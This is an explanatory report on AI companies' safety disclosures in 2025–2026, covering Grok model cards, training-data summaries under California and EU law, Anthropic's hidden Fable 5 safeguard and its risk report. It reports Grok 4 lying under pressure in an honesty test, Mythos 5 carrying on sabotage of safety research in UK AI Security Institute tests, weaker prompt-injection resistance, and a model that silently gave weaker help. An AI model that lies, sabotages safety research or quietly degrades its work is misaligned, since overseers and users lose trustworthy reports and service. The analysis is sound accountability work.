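xAI had responded to these results with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. It evidently agreed that the model needed more safeguards, which was the last of Marks's questions. But the card describes the versions “now available” to customers and gives no date for the filters. Outsiders still can't tell whether Grok 4 had them in July, or whether people spent six weeks using a model that outscored virologists without them.

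The Grok 4 model card has other gaps. On a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, even though it had been instructed to be honest. xAI said the instruction had reduced the lying but gave no figure for the model without it. The company ran no radiological or nuclear tests, arguing that governments already restrict the necessary information and materials. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, also found that xAI did not rate the biological or hacking risks under a safety framework.

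xAI judged the overall risk to be low, and the card seems to have attracted much less attention than its absence had. On 29 August, nine days after the date on the card, TIME still reported that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. The magazine may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it later than the date suggests. Either way, TIME's readers would have thought that there was no card.

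### Longer documents in 2026

Both companies have since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, and lists a Gemini 3.5 Flash card from May 2026. xAI issued cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026, and both reuse the refusal test from the Grok 4 card.

The documents have also grown. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take some 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's were the longest on average. The paper calls the Grok 4.6 card, published in August 2026, the first extensive one for any Grok model. That description is a little unfair, because xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published a month earlier, had more than 20 pages, including sections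 on hacking, biology and honesty.

A long document can contain little evidence about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has about 40 pages, but about 21 cover what the model is good at and only 11 cover safety. Many of those pages hold a single bar chart. xAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. Companies also divide their material differently, so a short card may come with a separate report, as Google promised in April 2025. Longer documents also leave more room for mistakes. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected its results on four tests and listed the changes at the front.

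Companies did not make firmer promises as their safety documents grew longer. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Grok 4.5's model card is longer than Grok 4's but less informative about virology. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, between Grok 4's two scores, although the questions may have differed because Grok 4 had answered only those without images. In Grok 4's 2025 card, xAI reported the human experts' score of 22.1% and described the model's performance as superhuman. In the biology section of Grok 4.5's card, xAI left out the human score and called the model's knowledge “solid but sub-threshold” without giving the threshold. A reader who saw only the later card could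 easily take 65.5% for a modest result.

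## Training data: what disclosure laws made companies publish

California and the European Union now require AI companies by law to disclose information about their training data, which OpenAI declined to describe when it released GPT-4. The promises that critics accused Google and xAI of breaking in 2025, by contrast, were voluntary. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU has been able to fine companies under its law since 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published summaries under both laws, but an author still can't tell from them whether a company trained on a particular book.

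### What the two laws require

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to anyone who builds or substantially changes a generative AI system for public use. Before offering the system to Californians, even for free, the developer must post a “high-level summary” of the training data on its website. The law covers systems released since January 2022, with exceptions for some used in security, aviation and defence. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it.

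The Act doesn't define “high-level”. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that the phrase replaced a stricter standard, a “description of each dataset”, and infers that legislators thought a company's choice of datasets might be proprietary. The Act doesn't separately protect trade secrets. It also sets no penalty, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

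Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model, open or closed, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

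Companies must answer the questions in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission protected trade secrets by asking less about some sources than others. A company must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or video. It must name a supplier's private dataset only if the dataset is already publicly known, and for licensed data it only ticks boxes. It must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, by amount of content taken. It reports the total size in one of three very broad ranges and can keep the exact mix secret. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed precise figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had “watered down” the detail.

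### OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has seven pages. Some of its answers are specific, and others avoid the question.

| The Commission's question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest date of collection | “some data collected no later than 6 August 2026” |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version |
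| Licences from rights holders: yes or no? | “Other (see below)” |
| Names of crawlers | GPTBot |
| Top 10% of scraped domain names | Types of site, such as “legal and government resources” |
| Did it train on conversations with this model? | No |
| Did it train on data from its other products? | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and others it didn't name |

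The question about licences has only two boxes, so OpenAI added a third. It explained that it enters “broad partnerships” that may include access to material such as archives, but doesn't pursue partnerships solely for public data. This explanation doesn't make clear whether OpenAI paid anyone for the right to train on their work.

The two answers about users' data are easy to misread. The first, "No", covers only conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, and it is presumably accurate because hardly anyone could have talked to the model before its release. Conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT come under the next question, so someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't used people's chats.

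OpenAI reported that its scraped data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Someone else may have gathered the earliest pages for it, though the Commission wants companies to report ready-made collections such as Common Crawl under a different heading.

DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4, trained on 33 trillion, would fall in the same disclosed size range as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can use the range to set a minimum token count in the formula for training compute, but not to estimate total compute.

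Website owners learn that blocking GPTBot should keep OpenAI's crawler away in future. Readers also get a partial answer to the question about pirated material that Ilya Sutskever left unanswered in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for sites known for persistent copyright infringement, using an American government list of piracy markets “as a signal”, but didn't say whether it had excluded every site on the list. Owners can't find out whether OpenAI has already used their sites, because it replaced the domain names with categories. Even if OpenAI had named every domain required, the list would have omitted the smallest 90%, which probably include most illustrators' and bloggers' own sites. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies tell these owners on request whether their sites were used.

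### The shorter Californian summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI gave the number of data points as “trillions of tokens” and wrote that it uses “a variety of techniques” to clean the data. California asks whether the datasets include any copyrighted data, and OpenAI answered that they include data that “may be protected by copyright”. Copyright covers almost any recent text automatically, so the answer for a collection this large is almost certainly yes. OpenAI also wrote that it first used its datasets in 2021, a year after it published GPT-3. It may have meant only the datasets behind systems that the law covers, but it didn't say so.

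Anthropic gave more explanation. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two companies' disclosures, found that Anthropic went through the items one by one. Anthropic said that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, that personal information is only “incidentally” present in them, and that its approach to public content is “standard industry practice”. Neither company named any datasets. The smaller company Inflection AI wrote in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that it used “publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets”, a description that would also fit most of its competitors.

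### Copyright suits and rivals

Mondaq's *EU Releases AI Training Data Template* points out that a company that describes its training data sources for the EU may expose itself to lawsuits in the United States. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. If Reddit is right, a full list of domains in Anthropic's EU summary would have provided evidence for the lawsuit.

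Rights holders have to prove that their work was used in training, and a European case shows how hard that can be. The publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how the law applies to the chatbot's training and its answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges that the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The best evidence of whether it had would be Google's own records. The judges may still disagree with Szpunar.

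According to Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He said that AI companies were collaborating more with rights holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. Unlike a large news agency, an individual illustrator probably can't negotiate such a contract.

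xAI put more weight on rivalry. It sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect, and called the law a “trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime” that gives competitors a roadmap (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). It argued that the state was taking its property, compelling it to speak and enforcing a law too vague to follow. In a later brief, according to Popular AI, it argued that competitors could learn which data to gather even from an incomplete list. That is plausible for an unusual source, but much less so for Common Crawl, which anyone can download.

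On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which American states have more freedom to regulate. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he also found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of sources.

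California's lawyers have defended AB 2013 partly by stressing how little it demands. They say the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret the company would have to publish. If the state wins on that argument, it may find it harder to insist on more detail than OpenAI's 300 words. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a loss for the state would undermine other AI transparency laws too.

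### From five summaries to eighty

In Europe, companies seem to have responded more to the prospect of fines than to the legal duty to publish. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search found five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began, and none came from a major company. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement started and more than seven months after the model's release. It dated the GPT-6 Astra summary one day before that model went on the EU market.

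The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 summaries in early August. Its list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but can't find one for. Four are IBM's, although IBM scores highly on broader measures of transparency.

The lab gives each summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (the information in it) and one for usefulness (how far people can act on that information).

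| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab accused most companies of trying to “box-tick their way out” of their obligations. It found no company that named the websites it crawled. It also objected to noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it “may use” certain methods to filter out illegal content. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse.

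These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and only the AI Office can decide whether a company has complied. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), and some questions concerned copyright. The office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the company trained on a particular work.

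### Decisions about selection and filtering

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a fuller list of sources would leave out a lot. Each company chooses which pages its crawler should fetch first, and Orr cites research suggesting that these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. Each company also chooses which pages to discard. Suppose two companies start from the same copy of the web. One keeps pages that read like an encyclopedia, and the other keeps forum posts as well. Both could truthfully write, as OpenAI did, that they had filtered the data “for quality and safety”, but their models would learn from very different writing.

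The Commission deliberately left these decisions out to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" secret. Its question about removing illegal content explicitly excludes choices made to improve a model's abilities. Orr also complains that companies write their documentation afterwards and turn a messy series of judgements into a tidy story, which hides where they might have decided differently. He compares the current summaries to "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

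Orr doubts that more detailed lists would do much for accountability. That seems right for researchers who want to know why a model favours some groups or languages, but it is less convincing for novelists, who could act on a list of books without knowing why the company chose them.

### Contamination that outsiders can't check

Filtering also determines whether test questions remain in the training data. When a company says it removed them, outsiders would need to search the final text to confirm it, and neither law lets them do that. The EU's 3% rule is far too coarse to reveal a benchmark. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A benchmark with 500 questions of 200 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, one three-millionth of that threshold.

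If OpenAI had named the dated versions of Common Crawl it used, researchers could search them for a benchmark's questions. A match would show that OpenAI had downloaded the questions, though it might have removed them later. If researchers found no match, that would prove little, because the questions could have come from OpenAI's own crawler, a partner, a user's chat or synthetic data from an older model that had memorised them. OpenAI's collection date doesn't rule out much either, since it covers only "some data".

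California's AB 2013 defines training to include testing, so FrontierMath, which OpenAI used to test o3, might count as training data even if no model ever learned from it. A complete list under the law could therefore include a benchmark without showing whether scores on it were contaminated.

Some of the missing information may be in other documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an AI model to score the documentation of 26 downloadable code-writing models on 20 topics, including contamination checks. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone and 2.82 with the documents they linked to.

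### Projects that publish their data

A few developers have published enough for others to repeat their data preparation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases the training text of its OLMo models and the code that filtered it, so anyone can check whether the text contains a test question and see how the institute selected it. The Swiss project behind Apertus publishes its data preparation scripts, so others can rebuild the dataset from public sources. The French company Pleias offers its Common Corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text for download, and Hugging Face has listed the public datasets behind its small SmolLM3 model and their proportions. The AI Accountability Lab gave Pleias, Apertus and SmolLM3 some of its best grades, which shows that developers can fill in the EU's form well.

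These developers have less to lose from openness than OpenAI does, because they train mostly on data that anyone can already obtain and their models are much less capable than GPT-6 Astra. Publishing a dataset can also bring legal trouble. Several companies trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Because it was public, authors could look up their own titles in it, and a copyright complaint eventually forced its host to take it down.

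## Claude Fable 5: a restriction in the system card but not in the launch post

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post listed three kinds of safeguard and promised that users would know when one applied. Only the 319-page system card disclosed a fourth, which would weaken some answers without the user's knowledge. Readers objected within hours, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy late the next day.

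### Three safeguards or four

Fable 5 belongs to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of models. In April the company had given the first Mythos model only to selected organisations, partly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. To make Fable 5 safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. Anthropic said in the launch post that the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it. A small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

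The fourth safeguard applied to requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage describing it, but a forum essay, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), quotes the original in full.

| | Launch post | Section 1.5 of the original system card |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Building frontier language models, including the design of AI chips |
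| What happens | Opus 4.8 answers | Fable 5 answers, but less effectively |
| What the user learns | “Users will be informed whenever this occurs” | The safeguards “will not be visible to the user” |
| How often | Less than 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations |

Read literally, the promise to inform users covered only the three areas in the launch post, so it was true. Two other statements are harder to defend. Anthropic wrote, “Below we discuss each of Fable 5’s new safeguards in turn”, but did not discuss the hidden one. It also wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Sessions with the hidden safeguard also involved no fallback, so the claim included them, even though Anthropic was deliberately limiting the model's help.

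The launch post referred readers to the system card for the company's “wider suite of safeguards”. But the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. A customer who read the launch post and the card's two-page summary would not have learned about the fourth safeguard.

### The first two days

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a reader listed the *System Card*'s main points 42 minutes after the discussion of it began. The only restrictions on the list were those for biology and cybersecurity. Ten minutes later, someone else quoted the passage. By Wednesday it had spread well beyond the forum. Willison (2026) linked to Jonathon Ready's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and wrote that he believed Anthropic had never before announced this kind of silent intervention.

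The critics complained that Anthropic was withholding its best model's help from AI researchers and that it was doing so secretly. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, was angrier about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, even if they frustrated people. But he called a model that “gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me” misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its user wants. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the secrecy “shockingly hostile and a terrible look”, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

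The forum essay explained how the secrecy could do harm even if Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, about 300 requests in every million, was right. Users complain when a visible filter blocks a harmless request, and their complaints help the company improve the filter. Nobody can report a mistake they can't see, so a hidden filter could stay too broad, or become broader, without outsiders noticing. The essay's author had talked to friends who work on AI safety. Almost none could tell whether their research counted as frontier development, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's estimate didn't count people who only suspected that the safeguard had affected them.

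Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected mainly to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He thought the leading company should agree not to use its best model for such work and let everyone else use it. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety “has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs”.

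Some critics described the restriction as broader than Anthropic had. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at the company, joked that Fable 5 would refuse to help with AI for cancer or become "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease. The system card named much narrower targets, such as the systems that companies use to train very large models. But Anthropic didn't publish a precise boundary, and researchers couldn't find it by noticing which requests triggered the safeguard.

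### Anthropic's reasons and its apology

In the original passage, Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. The first was that it worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems “without necessarily having commensurate safeguards”, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. The second was that its terms of service prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical safeguard would work against people who ignored the terms. Neither reason explains why the safeguard had to be secret.

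Anthropic explained why it had hidden the restriction only when it agreed to make it visible, late on Wednesday evening according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust, and that an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly while interfering with very few harmless requests. It called this “the wrong tradeoff” and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

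The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison was pleased, though he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. Lambert praised the speed of the change but wrote that it didn't fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken.

The visible version also has a drawback. Anthropic warned that it might block harmless requests more often. In a comment under the forum essay, one user reported that Fable 5 had already switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user thought Opus had done the work well and said they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

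The next day a company spokesperson added a third reason, national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding that lead, for instance by optimising an adversary's chips. Anthropic may have had this in mind from the start, since the original passage mentioned chip design, but the passage didn't mention foreign adversaries. National security also can't justify the whole restriction, which applied to American competitors too.

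### What the revised card records

Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June with a changelog at the front. Most of the entries are small. Anthropic switched to American spelling, for example, and corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. The longest entry concerns the hidden safeguard and lists four changes:

- Section 1.5 now describes a safeguard that hands the request to an Opus model.
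- Anthropic removed a footnote about how well models behaved under the earlier safeguard.
- It deleted the word "further" from another passage, because this safeguard was no longer different in kind from the others.
- The section on the model's welfare now makes clear that its concerns relate to the earlier version.

The changelog records that Anthropic replaced the safeguard and links to the company's announcement on X. But Anthropic does not say in either the changelog or the new Section 1.5 that the first version was hidden from users. It also removed the 0.03% estimate from Section 1.5 and gave no new figure. Instead, it now writes only that the classifiers “should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research”. Readers who want the original wording have to find an old copy of the card or rely on people who quoted it.

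The welfare section describes some of the safeguard's history. Anthropic says the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and signs of apparent distress, which the launched version did not increase. During development, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documentation about the safeguards and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones before the launch. Anthropic had clearly thought about the safeguard at length, so it is hard to believe the company forgot to mention it in the launch post.

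Anthropic never corrected that post in the same way. It edited the text on launch day to credit a biotechnology company and later added notices about a service interruption. The post still lists only three areas covered by the classifiers.

### A disclosure that worked for specialists

The quick reversal counts in favour of system cards. Anthropic stated plainly that it would limit the model without telling users, specialists read the passage, and the company changed the policy in less than two days. Users could hardly have discovered the safeguard themselves, since a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary poor one. If Anthropic had left the passage out of the card as well, the safeguard might still be running undisclosed.

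Most people don't read system cards. Goldman and Quiroz-Gutierrez both described the passage about the restriction as "buried", which is a little unfair because it was on page 13, but the whole card would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. Launch-day news stories repeated the launch post's account. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the safeguards on hacking and biology and the automatic rerouting of requests. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers. A reader of these stories could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 either answered as well as it could or passed the question to another model.

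The system card did inform people about the restriction, but it reached specialists first, and the launch post misled those who relied on it until the specialists' protest reached the news. The outcome also depended on whom the restriction affected. AI researchers read system cards, understand terms such as "pretraining pipelines" and have large followings on social media. If Anthropic had instead weakened Fable 5's answers about tenants' rights and disclosed this only on the same page of the card, few affected tenants would have seen it. One more sentence in the launch post would have told its readers about the restriction on the first day, though the critics would have been just as angry.

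### “Secret sabotage”

The headline of Goldman's article says researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", a phrase she attributes to Ball. The word "secret" is partly right. The policy was public from the first day, but users couldn't tell when Anthropic was applying it to them.

The word "sabotage" goes further than the card because it suggests damage to the user's work, such as a bug planted in a program, which the card did not describe. Anthropic wrote that Claude would “still respond helpfully” and that it expected little effect on the model's behaviour except to make it less effective at developing frontier models. The user could still get a worse program than they otherwise would have, and Anthropic didn't say how much worse. Someone who pays for a model's best work and unknowingly gets less has good reason to feel cheated.

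Engadget's headline said that researchers' work had been "sabotaged". Wired's headline, which Willison quotes, said only that the policy "could have" sabotaged researchers. Wired's version fits the evidence better, because the secrecy kept researchers from showing that the safeguard had affected them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez made the restriction sound milder than the card did. He wrote that Fable 5 would silently switch to a less capable model, but the original card said that it “will not fall back to a different model”. His description was closer to the later arrangement, except that it lacked the notice. Readers would not have learned from his article that Anthropic planned to alter the model itself or the prompt it received, which Lambert had also criticised.

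### The CAISS analysis

Researchers in Norway soon examined the rest of the card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a report by the research institute's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS). Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, which were unavailable when Simula published the summary because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an American export order. Anthropic later restored them.

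The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or private evaluation methods, and others need very large amounts of computation or settings that customers can't use. One such test in the system card is RiemannBench, a private set of 25 mathematics problems. Mythos 5 scored 55% on it and its predecessor scored 43%, a difference of only three problems.

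Another obstacle is that the public can't use Mythos 5. In the card's main table of results, 15 of the 26 rows give a score for Mythos 5 and none for Fable 5. Where the table scores both models, the difference can matter. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and the older Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 handed over to Opus in about a fifth of attempts, so ordinary customers got less than a third of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Anthropic published these figures and explained the cause, which is more than OpenAI did for o3 or Meta for Maverick.

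CAISS also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Simula's summary doesn't list them, but the card has a similar gap in its section on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Anthropic refers readers to the card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for its checks on whether the model had memorised the answers. That card describes the method but doesn't include the results for Mythos 5. Even so, CAISS judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'.

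The researchers' most serious criticism concerns safety results that had got worse. They reported that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. They also found that it was worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling self-harm. CAISS called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, because the card reported the declines “quietly beneath a reassuring headline”.

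That is a fair description of the research result. The executive summary says that Mythos 5's behaviour was roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and leaves this test out. But Simula's summary also omits an important fact, that the institute started Mythos 5 partway through a task, with a record of earlier steps aimed at compromising the research, and measured whether the model carried on. Anthropic argued that, for this reason, the result was not actively dangerous. Simula wrote that the model “actively works against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour”, which sounds as if the model had started the sabotage by itself. Simula's summary also gives only the ratio, so readers can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

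The criticism is weaker on the other two results because readers of the executive summary could see that the record was mixed. Anthropic mentioned the decline on suicide and self-harm there, and a Hacker News reader was quoting it within an hour. On prompt injection, the summary places Mythos 5 between its two predecessors on tests of coding and computer use, but also reports the best result yet on an outside benchmark.

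In one place, the summary was less reassuring than the detailed section, calling the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to match in a second revision of its *System Card* (2026), dated 25 June. It also admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that it hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores.

CAISS found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and scores that outsiders can't reproduce are common across the industry. CAISS counted the hidden safeguard and the reduced detail on contamination among a few choices that seemed specific to Anthropic. The card also omits some facts that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 three years earlier. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and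 methods. Although the card is more than three times as long as the GPT-4 report, outsiders still can't use it to estimate the model's training compute.

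## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: the public version and the private one

On 14 August 2026, two months after it replaced the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, Anthropic published its second risk report. The company had written a public version and a private one, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read both. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described a difference between them. Outsiders usually have to estimate what a company left out of a document, as they did with GPT-4's training compute, but METR had read the missing text.

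The 186-page public version covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Parts of it are candid. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. The difference that METR described concerns automated R&D, the danger that AI systems take over research and development, including the work of building better AI. Anthropic rated this danger as low, but ai.rud.is thought it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure.

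### “Not yet by a factor of 2”

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

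The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But it gave readers a poor idea of Anthropic's estimate, because it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was of it.

Journalists could only report what Anthropic had published. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) fairly summarized the public version when it said the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Readers had to wait almost twelve weeks for METR's correction.

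Competition doesn't explain this omission well. Rivals knew from the public version that the speed-up was significant but below 2, and they would have learned nothing about Anthropic's methods from "probably just under 2, though we aren't sure". Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish the comparison. The estimate may have been more sensitive in August than in November, but it can't have been among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

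### The early-warning threshold

The number 2 also appears in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold that the July 2026 version calls “dramatically accelerated progress due to AI”. Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
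2. AI is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The factor is therefore the ratio of the new rate of improvement to the old one. If a company's best score on some index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, the factor is 1.97, and the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in 1.97 years. A factor of 2 would add only 11 days' worth of progress at the old rate.

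That small difference mattered because a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would naturally conclude that Anthropic was still below its threshold. METR, which had seen the private version and much other internal data, thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it in July. Even if the true factor was 1.9, the public wording doesn't settle the question, because the threshold also applies when the company only expects progress to double.

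The factor measures overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to double it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates that the speed-up has to be perhaps 10. If better methods produced between a half and two thirds of past progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (With an equal split, for example, ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.) Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra widens the range for methods to 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty, and gets 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises this to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find once the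 easy ones are used up.

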